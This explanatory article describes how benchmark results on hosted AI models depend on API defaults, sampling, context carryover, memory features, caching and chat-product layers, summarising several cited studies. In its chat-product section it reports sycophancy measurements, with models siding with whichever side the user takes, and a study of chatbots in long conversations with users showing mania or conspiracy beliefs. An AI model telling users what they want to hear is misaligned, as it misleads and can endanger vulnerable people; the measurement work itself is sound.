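# Reproducing AI Model Evaluations Run Through APIs

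## What an API evaluation consists of and what it means to reproduce one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies run AI models on benchmarks to measure what the models can do and to compare them. The developers of most commercial models keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The evaluator's code sends requests to the API and receives replies. The evaluator cannot confirm from these alone that a score from June and a score from November measure the same thing, because that depends partly on facts that only the developer knows.

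### One question, from harness to grade

To ask a model a benchmark question such as "What is 17 × 24?", the evaluator's software, called the harness, reads the question from a file, adds any instructions the evaluator has chosen, and builds a request. The example request in *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, has four parts: a model name (claude-opus-5-5), a cap of 4,096 output tokens, one user message, and an effort level of "medium". Many other fields are optional. Those in Anthropic's Ruby code library include a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), temperature, a speed setting, and the tools the model may call.

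If the harness leaves out a field, the provider fills in a default value. For example, reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, and Anthropic set the default to high on Claude Opus 5 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5. If the harness doesn't set effort, an evaluator who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 by changing only the model name also lowers the effort by one level, and may attribute the result to the model. The token cap covers the model's reasoning and its reply together, so at high effort a cap that used to be large enough may cut off the reply before the answer appears.

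The harness sends the request to an endpoint, meaning one address and model name at one provider. Some evaluators go through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning-effort field for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the value on to Anthropic. The same harness code, if it used only this field to set low effort, would have run the model at its default effort on 21 June and at low effort a day later.

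The provider's software checks the request, may screen its content, and assigns it to one of many servers. Screening can determine which model answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, Anthropic placed classifiers (programs that sort prompts by topic) in front of Claude Fable 5. If they flagged a prompt, for instance as a biology or cybersecurity question, the API returned a refusal without sending the prompt to the model. The evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

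If the request passes, the model produces its reply one token at a time, and the API returns the text along with token counts and the reason the model stopped. A grader then decides whether the answer is right. For 17 × 24, a few lines of code can check for "408". An essay or a 3D drawing needs a person or another model as the grader.

Benchmarks for agents, which work through a task with tools, repeat this cycle many times for each task, and the requests get longer as the task proceeds. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a single request from Claude Code contains the user's message, the system prompt, tool definitions, a file of project notes, the conversation so far and any open files. If an evaluator uses such a product as the harness, the evaluation's requests include all of this too.

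| Link in the chain | What the evaluator controls | What the evaluator can only observe | What the evaluator cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and request | Wording, system prompt, settings, tools | Errors when the provider rejects a setting | Defaults that the provider does not document |
| Routing and screening | Choice of provider and endpoint | Refusals, delays | Screening rules, choice of server |
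| Model | The name in the request | Reply text, token counts, sometimes logprobs | Weights, serving software, hardware, often the full reasoning |
| Grader | Scoring rule, choice of grader | Each verdict | The inner workings of a grader that is itself a hosted model |

### Tokens, logprobs and temperature

A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in their tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Anthropic estimates in *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* that the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than its older models did. A cap of 4,096 tokens therefore holds about 23% less text on the newer models, which is another way an unchanged setting can have a different effect.

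At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The serving software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the following token.

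Suppose a model can follow "17 × 24 =" with only two tokens, the correct "408" with a logit of 2 and the incorrect "418" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39 and 2.72, so "408" has a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, and "418" has 0.27. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles both logits, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of "408" approaches 1. At exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the token with the largest logit instead.

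Temperature therefore affects accuracy as well as variety. On this question, the model is right 73% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. If the wrong answer, "418", had the larger logit, the model would be right some of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0.

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. At temperature 1, it is −0.31 for "408" and −1.31 for "418". The logprob of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Some APIs return logprobs, which let an evaluator see from a single reply that the odds of "408" to "418" are 73 to 27. Without them, the evaluator has to send the same request many times to estimate the odds.

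Temperature 0 does not always give the same reply, because of how models are served. Anthropic warned in its 2025 API documentation that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Many newer models no longer support the setting. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets temperature to anything but its default, and Anthropic warns in its *Claude Platform release notes* that the same can happen on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. OpenRouter instead drops the temperature from requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and processes them without returning an error, so an evaluator could in good faith publish "temperature 0" for a run that never used it.

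### Three standards of reproduction

Evaluators may use "reproducing a result" to mean getting identical text from the model, the same distribution of answers, or the same benchmark score or conclusion within error. People who disagree about whether a result "reproduces" are sometimes applying different standards to the same pair of runs.

Identical text means the same characters in the same order. Debugging requires it when, for example, a harness crashes on question 212 and the programmer needs the exact reply that caused the crash. A saved copy of that reply is usually more useful than a second run.

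An evaluation reproduces the same distribution if, over many repetitions, each possible answer comes up as often as before, so "408" still appears 73% of the time and "418" 27%. An auditor who suspects that a provider has altered a model needs this standard, because a model can change while its score or its text stays the same. If the model answers five more chemistry questions correctly and five fewer law questions, its total is unchanged. If the probability of "408" falls from 0.73 to 0.60, a run at temperature 0 still prints "408".

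Ranking models requires only that the score, or the conclusion drawn from it, stay the same within chance error. This standard is much easier to meet than exact repetition of the replies, which is improbable for any long text. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting that exact reply is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. But a benchmark score can stay the same within chance error even when nearly every reply differs between runs, because most of the variation doesn't affect the grade. For example, "408" and "17 × 24 = 408" are both correct answers to the same question.

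Even changes that do affect grades tend to offset one another. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, about 32 of the grades will change between two runs, because each question has a 0.16 probability of going from right to wrong and the same probability of going from wrong to right. The expected score is 80 in both runs, and the actual totals will typically differ by a few points.

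A reproduction can also match an evaluation's score without supporting its conclusion, or the reverse. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives AI agents freelance projects that human professionals had already completed, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

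Because human grading is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge and published the results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, and then applied it to two newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human graders, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A team that replaced the human graders with this judge would roughly reproduce the ranking but overstate the two newer models' scores by a factor of two to three.

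### A score belongs to a configuration

Anthropic's newest result on the same benchmark shows that a model's name does not fully specify what was tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the results table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an automation rate of 41.3% for the model, compared with 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 41.3% is labelled "High effort". The other three scores have no label, which, according to the note under the table, means they come from each model's highest available effort.

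Fable 5.2 has five effort levels. High is the middle one and the default, with "xhigh" and "max" above it. The figure of 41.3% is therefore for Fable 5.2 at its default effort, while its competitors in the same row ran at their maximum. Fable 5.2 would not necessarily have scored higher at max. Anthropic reports in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* that most of the gain in capability is already there at high, and that gains above it are uneven and depend on the task. The effect of lowering effort is more predictable. On most of the coding and office work tests that Anthropic follows, Fable 5.2 did better at high than at medium, so an evaluator who ran the index at medium and got a lower number would not have contradicted Anthropic. Elsewhere in the table, Fable 5.2's score on a coding benchmark is labeled "Xhigh effort", so the model's column holds results from at least two configurations.

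Scale Labs' leaderboard for the index handles this by giving each configuration its own row. One snapshot of GPT-5.2 (a dated version that the provider commits to keeping unchanged) appears twice, with 2.50% at medium effort and 2.08% at the default. These percentages are consistent with six and five of the benchmark's 240 projects. A difference of one project is far too small to attribute to the effort setting, and Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. Separate rows are still good practice because they let readers judge the difference themselves.

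Effort is only one part of a configuration. For its tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's coding agent, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher price. Scale Labs' original method used a $30 cap and a different harness. Between the benchmark's launch and the Fable 5 test, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Both the models and the setup around them had improved, so the two rates alone don't show how much each contributed. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% likewise measures progress between models only to the extent that the budget, harness, critic and graders stayed the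 same.

A model's weights, the numbers produced by training, do not by themselves determine its score. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are one underlying model with different safeguards. Safeguards can change a result substantially, as shown by the evaluation company Vals AI's tests of the earlier Fable 5, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* summarises. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things, so a later evaluator who knows only "Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond" cannot tell which one to try to reproduce.

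### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. An evaluator who downloads them can store them, record a checksum to detect any alteration, keep the serving software, and run the same test years later. The evaluator can also inspect every logit. Hardware and software can still cause differences between runs, but the evaluator controls both, so identical text is a realistic aim with enough care. An evaluator who rents the same model from a hosting company loses this advantage, because they cannot directly check whether the host is running the published weights.

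An evaluator can repeat a test on a hosted model only while the provider offers that model. On its reference page *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic gives a release date of 9 June 2026 and promises not to retire the model before 9 June 2027. Access can lapse sooner, as it did when Anthropic made Fable 5 unavailable for a period after launch before restoring it. Notice of retirement can also be short. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. Once a provider has withdrawn a model from every endpoint, outsiders can regrade saved replies but can no longer ask the model new questions or repeat old ones.

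## How context carries over between questions and how evaluators prevent it

Answering a question does not change a model's weights. The model computes each reply from the tokens in the request, so a model that has just answered "What is 17 × 24?" cannot identify that question if the next request leaves it out. A stateless query is a request that the model answers using only the context in that request. Most benchmarks assume stateless queries because their scores are averages over questions that should not affect one another.

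Chatbots seem to remember because the software around the model puts earlier material into the new request. In an example from Google's *Interactions API*, the user gives the name Phil in one request and asks "What is my name?" in the next. The model can answer because the second request refers to the first and Google's server adds the earlier exchange to the input. In an evaluation, earlier material can come from the harness, the provider's stored conversations, a chat product's memory feature, or files that an agent left on disk.

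### Conversation history

The simplest way to hold a conversation through an API is to send the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the default. The caller keeps a list of messages, adds each reply and the next question, and sends the full list. In a benchmark, this carries earlier questions into later ones if the programmer creates the list once, before the loop over questions, instead of once per question. The model then receives question 200 along with the 199 earlier questions and its answers to them.

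Carried-over context can raise or lower a score. For example, "What is 408 ÷ 24?" is easier right after "What is 17 × 24?" A model may also copy the format of its earlier replies, which helps if the grader expects that format and hurts if it doesn't. A long history also leaves less room for the reply, because the request and the reply share a limited context window. OpenAI warns that the API may truncate output that exceeds this window. Starting a new message list for each question removes all of these effects.

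Providers can now also keep the conversation history on their own servers. In OpenAI's Responses API, a request can include the ID of an earlier response, and OpenAI adds the preceding exchanges to the input. The request can instead name a conversation object, to which OpenAI adds each new exchange. Google has a similar field for earlier interactions, and Anthropic is testing "message threads". OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains that the older Chat Completions API leaves the caller to manage the history. The documentation of gemini-ex, an independent code library, describes Google's older generateContent calls the same way.

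| API | What the provider stores by default | When earlier turns reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | Every response, for 30 days | The request names an earlier response or a conversation, or the caller resends them |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | Completions from new accounts | The caller resends them |
| Google Interactions | Every interaction, for 55 days (paid) or 1 day (free) | The request names an earlier interaction, or the caller resends them |
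| Anthropic Messages | No conversation state, unless the caller uses the beta threads | The caller resends them or continues a thread |

OpenAI's Responses API and Google's Interactions API store replies by default, but the model receives an earlier exchange only if the new request names it, so leaving storage on does not by itself contaminate the benchmark. Setting the "store" field to false is still a sensible precaution. On Google's API it makes chaining impossible, so a faulty harness can't accidentally link questions through the server.

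Conversation objects need more care because the 30-day limit does not apply to them. If an evaluator saves a conversation's ID in a configuration file in June and reruns the harness with it in November, the model could receive June's questions and answers as context for the November questions.

Evaluators can catch most of these mistakes by checking input token counts. In Anthropic's examples, "Hello, Claude" uses 12 input tokens on its own, and a three-message conversation that begins with it uses 30. OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain as input, so the count includes history that OpenAI stores. If the count keeps rising from question to question when the questions are of similar length, the harness is probably carrying history forward.

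### Memory features in chat products

A chat product can carry over context from more sources than an API. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Starting a new chat for each question clears only the current conversation. Deleting old chats isn't enough, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately and deletions don't take effect immediately. ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response, so some benchmark questions may get extra context and others none. OpenAI shows under the reply some of the material used, but warns that the list may be incomplete.

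If an evaluator discusses a benchmark's hardest questions in ChatGPT and then runs the benchmark from the same account, ChatGPT could give the model notes from those discussions. The score would then partly measure the evaluator's explanations. Evaluators can avoid this by using a separate account with memory, custom instructions and connected apps turned off.

Researchers have also used temporary chats to audit ChatGPT. OpenAI promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that these chats "won't use memory", but it changed this in late August 2026, as Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT*. Users now choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before their first message and can't switch later, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. An evaluation protocol that specifies only "use a temporary chat" therefore no longer reliably excludes memory.

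Even in an unpersonalized chat, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations to help ChatGPT respond more safely. This hardly matters for arithmetic tests, but it could affect a test of how ChatGPT responds to a user in crisis. For that kind of test, a new account with no history is more reliable than an old one with personalization turned off.

### Files that an agent leaves behind

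An agent can pass information from one task to the next even if every task starts a new conversation, because its working folder persists. One task may leave behind a finished script, a log of test results or an installed package that helps with the next, or a broken configuration that makes the next impossible. Claude Code includes a file of project notes in its requests, so anything the agent writes to that file during one task can reach the model in the next without the agent opening it.

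Repeated attempts at the same task are especially vulnerable to carryover. If an agent fails and the harness starts a second attempt in the same folder, the agent may find most of a solution left over from the first. The share of tasks solved within three attempts would then reflect one continued attempt at each task instead of three independent ones.

Evaluators usually prevent carryover by running each attempt in a fresh container, an isolated file system with its own software that the harness can create from a saved image in seconds. When the agent finishes, the harness copies out the results and destroys the container. It also has to reset anything outside the container that the agent can change, such as a shared database, a code repository or an online account.

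### Prompt caching

Prompt caching can look like memory because the provider saves data from one request and reuses it in a later one. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. OpenAI saves these numbers for the beginning of a prompt. If a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model can load the saved numbers instead of recomputing them.

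Suppose each benchmark request consists of the same 2,000 tokens of instructions followed by a different question. The second request can reuse the cached computation for the instructions, but it can't reuse anything computed from the first question, because that question is not part of the second request. Caching saves time and money without adding any text to the model's input.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that caching has no effect on the output and that different organizations never share a cache. OpenAI also states that caching doesn't change how the model generates its output, and that identical requests can still produce different replies because the model writes a new one each time. Outsiders cannot inspect either system, but evaluators who doubt these assurances can compare runs with and without caching. Anthropic's API has a request field that enables caching. OpenAI turns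 it on by default, but on GPT-5.6 and later models evaluators can avoid it by selecting the explicit caching mode and marking no text to cache.

Evaluators who change a benchmark prompt to make better use of the cache also change the test. OpenAI's newer models, for example, cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, and the company suggests that developers whose shared instructions are shorter than that consider adding useful instructions or examples.

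Caching can also hide a leak from an evaluator who watches token counts. The "input_tokens" field in Anthropic's replies counts only the tokens after the last cached section. If a harness resends a growing history with automatic caching on, this number can stay small while the full input grows with every question. To get the full input size, the evaluator has to add the cache-read and cache-write counts to "input_tokens".

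### A check for leakage

An evaluator can test for leaks between questions without knowing where they might come from. The evaluator first asks each question alone, in a new conversation with no stored material, then runs all the questions through the normal harness in one order, and then runs them again in reverse order. If the harness isolates questions properly, each question has the same chance of being answered correctly in all three runs.

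Comparing only the total scores from the two orders can miss a leak. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 408 ÷ 24?" correctly 80% of the time when each is asked alone, and always answers correctly when the other question came first. In either order, it gets the first question right 80% of the time and the second 100% of the time, so the expected total is 1.8 out of 2 both ways despite the leak. Evaluators can detect the leak by comparing these totals with the separate run, where the expected total is 1.6, or by comparing each question's results across the two orders.

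Many grades change between two runs by chance, even when no context leaks between questions. Running the separate version twice shows how many. If 32 of 100 grades change between those two runs and 33 change between the two orders, there is no sign of a leak. If 50 change between the two orders, the difference is worth investigating. Detecting small leaks takes many repetitions.

Reversing the order of the questions cannot reveal context that stays the same throughout the test, such as a custom instruction or a memory saved beforehand. An evaluator can check for some of this context by telling the chatbot a made-up fact in one conversation, such as that a locker number is 5172, and asking for the number in another. A correct answer shows that information carried over, but a wrong one is only weak evidence that nothing did, because memory features are selective.

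Shuffling the questions varies which neighbouring question affects each one, for better or worse, but does not stop context from leaking between them. It is therefore a fallback for cases where isolation depends on people following instructions, as in a study with hundreds of volunteers.

### The experiment by Wang, Ho and Koyejo

*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared stateless API calls with the answers people get from their own accounts. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in, pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly, at temperature 1, to the APIs for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models they had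 asked participants to use.

According to the methods appendix of the preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants received 13 prompts in random order and were told to open a new chat for each. ChatGPT users also had to confirm that memory was on. Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and credit cards. The other four came from two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and ETHICS (judgements about everyday morality).

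When the researchers asked for companies the user might like, the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' own accounts. Recommendations were more varied in users' accounts on all nine prompts and by all three measures. One measure was Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each option's share of all recommendations. For 100 replies with five recommendations each, entropy ranges from ln 5 (1.61), if every reply lists the same five options, to ln 500 (6.21), if no option repeats.

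The Tesla result isn't evidence about accuracy, because "What are some companies I might like?" has no single right answer, and a good reply depends on who is asking. The benchmark questions are more relevant to scores. On one of the MMLU questions, different users' chatbots gave all four possible answers between them. But Wang and colleagues deliberately chose four questions on which the API's answers already varied, so the results can't show how often personalization changes an answer on a typical question.

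The comparison also can't isolate the effect of memory. ChatGPT and Gemini differ from the bare APIs in other ways, including any instructions the products add, and no group of participants used the chat products with memory off. The survey may have increased personalization because it invited ChatGPT users to fill in their custom instructions before they began.

Copying and pasting introduced further errors. Wang and colleagues examined 50 sampled links to participants' ChatGPT conversations. Fifteen didn't work and three led to a different question. Of the remaining 32, four contained earlier conversation, against the instructions, and one had substantively incorrect content. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account. Those who finished may therefore have had unusually extensive chat histories.

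A second experiment avoids most of these problems because it used only the APIs. The researchers ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, which they call sock puppets. In one version, they placed a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, before the questions. In another, they gave the model a short description of the user, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in a village. They compared the scores with those from ten ordinary runs.

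Scores varied more across simulated users than across ordinary runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user's score was lower than the score from any ordinary run. This is the study's best evidence that retained context can affect a benchmark score, because only the added text changed, not the model or the questions. It also fits earlier work by Hankache and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite as finding that benchmark performance declines in multi-turn conversations.

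The study's broader claims from this experiment are less certain. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with the added conversations that it had not given in any of the ten ordinary runs. Some of these new answers would appear by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, the probability that the answer is missing from ten runs and then appears in another ten is 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%. A second set of ten ordinary runs would have shown how much of the 23% came from the added text.

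Wang and colleagues also compare the spread across simulated users with the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on an MMLU leaderboard, and conclude that personalization could completely reorder the ranking. This could happen if the same user profile helped some models and hurt others, but if a profile lowered every model's score by three points, the ranking would stay the same. Testing this would require running the leading models with the same simulated users, and the experiment covered only two models.

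Both models are now several generations old, and OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 in OpenAI's measurements, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The 2025 percentages are therefore a poor guide to whether the effect is larger or smaller today.

### Isolation and realistic use

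Wang and colleagues argue that stateless tests miss how models behave with the people who use them. For example, an educational model might pass a stateless test of child safety but still pose risks that emerge as it accumulates a history with a child. They recommend adding simulated users to benchmarks, and they ask developers to share realistic user profiles and explain how personalization works.

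Their argument is strong for tests meant to predict what users will experience, but weaker for tests meant to find out whether a model has changed. If someone repeated the study with the same 800 people today, the chatbots' models, the memory system and the participants' chat histories would all differ, and any of them could change the answers. Another team could not repeat the study exactly either, because it would need access to 800 private accounts.

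Simulated users can serve both purposes. The evaluator writes the profile or past conversation into the request, so the query is still stateless and another evaluator can send the same text a year later. For comparisons over time, it makes sense to keep the plain version of the benchmark as the baseline and report each simulated user as a separate configuration. It is less clear how well these configurations represent real people. In the 2025 study, the short profiles tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real accounts did, while real accounts gave more varied answers to the MMLU questions.

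### Scripted histories for multi-turn tests

Some tests evaluate conversation itself, so removing the history would make them meaningless. In an example from OpenAI's migration guide, the user asks for the capital of France and then asks "And its population?", which makes sense only after the first question.

Runs are harder to compare when the conversation history contains the model's own answers, because those answers can vary. The model may answer the first question with "Paris" in one run and "Paris, a city of about two million people" in another. If the next question is about the city's population, the second run's history already contains the answer. Such differences can grow with each turn, until two runs of the same test effectively consist of different questions.

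A scripted history avoids this. The evaluator writes the earlier turns in advance, including the assistant's replies, and the harness sends them unchanged before the question being scored. Anthropic's API allows callers to write earlier assistant messages. Every run and every model then gets the same conversation. However, the model may have to continue from replies it would never have given. A test of whether a model contradicts itself over a long conversation needs the model's own replies, so the evaluator can instead save the full conversation and replay it up to any turn.

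The evaluator also has to check which instructions and settings the API carries over from one turn to the next. On OpenAI's API, referring to an earlier response doesn't carry over its top-level instructions. On Google's API, the system prompt, tools, temperature and thinking level each apply to only one interaction. If the harness sends these only on the first turn, the rest of the conversation runs without the evaluator's system prompt and at default settings.

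The model's earlier reasoning is easy to lose in the same way. Newer Claude models keep it in the conversation by default, while some older ones discard it when the user sends a new message. A bug in Claude Code also once deleted it. OpenAI found a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, when it ran reasoning models through the Responses API instead of Chat Completions with the same prompt and setup. One likely reason is that the Responses API can preserve reasoning between turns. A scripted history usually contains no reasoning, so its results are not directly comparable with those from a conversation the model conducted itself.

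## What chat products add to the model

A chat product still differs from an API after the user turns off its memory. ChatGPT, Gemini and coding agents such as Claude Code are programs that call a model. Their developers decide which instructions accompany the user's message, which model receives it, how long the model can reason and how much of the conversation is included. Any of these decisions can cause a chat artefact, meaning that the product affects the answer in a way the evaluator did not choose. Developers can also change these decisions without changing the model.

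### The layers between the user and the model

Chat products put a system prompt written by the provider in front of the user's message, usually without showing it. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in ChatGPT, a change that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list as a system prompt update. An evaluator who measured the tone of ChatGPT's replies on 21 and 23 January could have found a difference even if the model's weights had not changed.

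The product may also choose the model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system that switches between models automatically, and kept this routing in GPT-5.1 Auto. The router can override a user's choice. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model. A conversation labelled GPT-4o could therefore contain replies from GPT-5.

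Usage limits can have the same effect. Since March 2026, ChatGPT has used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when subscribers on plans such as Plus reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Someone who pastes in several hundred benchmark questions is much more likely than an ordinary user to reach that limit, and the later questions would then test a different model. Coding agents can split work between models too. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users complained that Claude Code handed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in its detailed logs.

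Chat products can also change how much reasoning a setting provides. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's "Light" and "Standard" thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking. By mistake, it also shortened "Extended", the setting for harder questions, and did not restore it until 4 February. Anyone who chose Extended during those 25 days to hold effort constant got less reasoning than before.

Search and other tools can raise a score by letting the model look up a fact or the benchmark's published answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) could turn off tools in ChatGPT and Claude but not web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to search. One chat interface also turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so their software had to type the questions to give the model the same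 text it received through the API.

| Layer | Can an API user reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Partly. Copies of some prompts circulate online, but they may be incomplete or out of date |
| Moderation | Only where the API has the same filters. API users cannot switch on a filter that exists only in the chat product |
| Routing | No, unless the product reveals which model wrote each reply |
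| Search and other tools | Partly. An API user can supply tools, but the product decides when and how to use its own |
| Default reasoning effort | Yes for Claude Code, which passes its setting to the API. For ChatGPT, only by guessing which API level matches a setting such as "Standard" |
| Context trimming | Yes, if the developer publishes the rule for what it removes |

### How much the layers change benchmark scores

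Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of chat products with APIs. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, running every question five times in the chat product and five times through the API. They turned off memory. To protect the comparison from model updates, they waited until every browser window and API program was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds. OpenAI changed one of the tested systems, GPT-5.3 Instant, ten days after data collection began, and OpenAI (2026) says its published safety scores for that model are for the version shipped on 26 February.

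The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs than in the chat products, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven did worse in the chat product, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test presents each moral dispute twice, once from each side, and a model fails the pair if it sides with the asker both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API and 44.2% in the Claude app.

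Average gaps of this size can reorder a leaderboard. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and chat scores averaged only 0.52. The correlation was lowest on benchmarks where the systems scored nearly the same, such as MMLU, and was 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

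Wang, Baumann and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat products through the API by adding publicly circulated system prompts for five of the systems. The prompts made the API's answers vary between runs about as much as the chat product's did, but the typical size of the accuracy gap did not shrink significantly. They did change some individual scores considerably. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash from 97.0% to 92.2%, almost exactly its 92.0% in the chat product. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the prompt lowered GPT-5.3 Instant from 88.3% to 63.0%, although ChatGPT scored 91.3%. Averaged over all 45 combinations of system and benchmark, the API's lead fell from 3.4 points to about half a point, but mainly because drops like this one offset the leads it kept elsewhere.

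Changing the sampling settings, including temperature, made no significant difference in any of eight trials, and changing reasoning effort made a significant difference in only one of eight. The biggest gap on an ordinary capability test was on WinoGrande, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. This gap is especially hard to explain with settings, because GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% through the API even with reasoning switched off. Grades for the same question matched across two ChatGPT runs 77.5% of the time, compared with 95.9% for two API runs. Occasional switching to a weaker model would produce this pattern, but so would other faults in the product, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

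Providers do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers in a chat product, so part of the gap the study found may come from different weights rather than from the layers around the model. The study's description of its method is inconsistent about whether every question started a new chat. However, in a check on the social bias test, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.3 Instant scored about the same with strictly separate chats, so context carried over from earlier questions is unlikely to explain that result.

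Wang, Baumann and colleagues compare the average gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5.0 points, with the 4.5-point absolute difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both run through the API without long reasoning. They conclude that moving to the chat product can lower scores as much as downgrading a full model version. The comparison is useful for scale, but "downgrading" is the wrong word because the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks.

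### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in long conversations

The layers of a chat product may matter more in a long personal conversation than in a single-turn benchmark question. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of mania or are drawn to conspiracy theories. They took 14 opening messages from a benchmark called Spiral-Bench. In one, the user has slept two hours, thinks the building's lifts are responding to them, and wants a plan for using this state. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, then played the user for 20 turns, instructed to be trusting and let the chatbot lead.

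Kirgis and colleagues ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and a temporary chat. The API conversations used chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, two endpoints OpenAI offers for developers to test the models used in ChatGPT.

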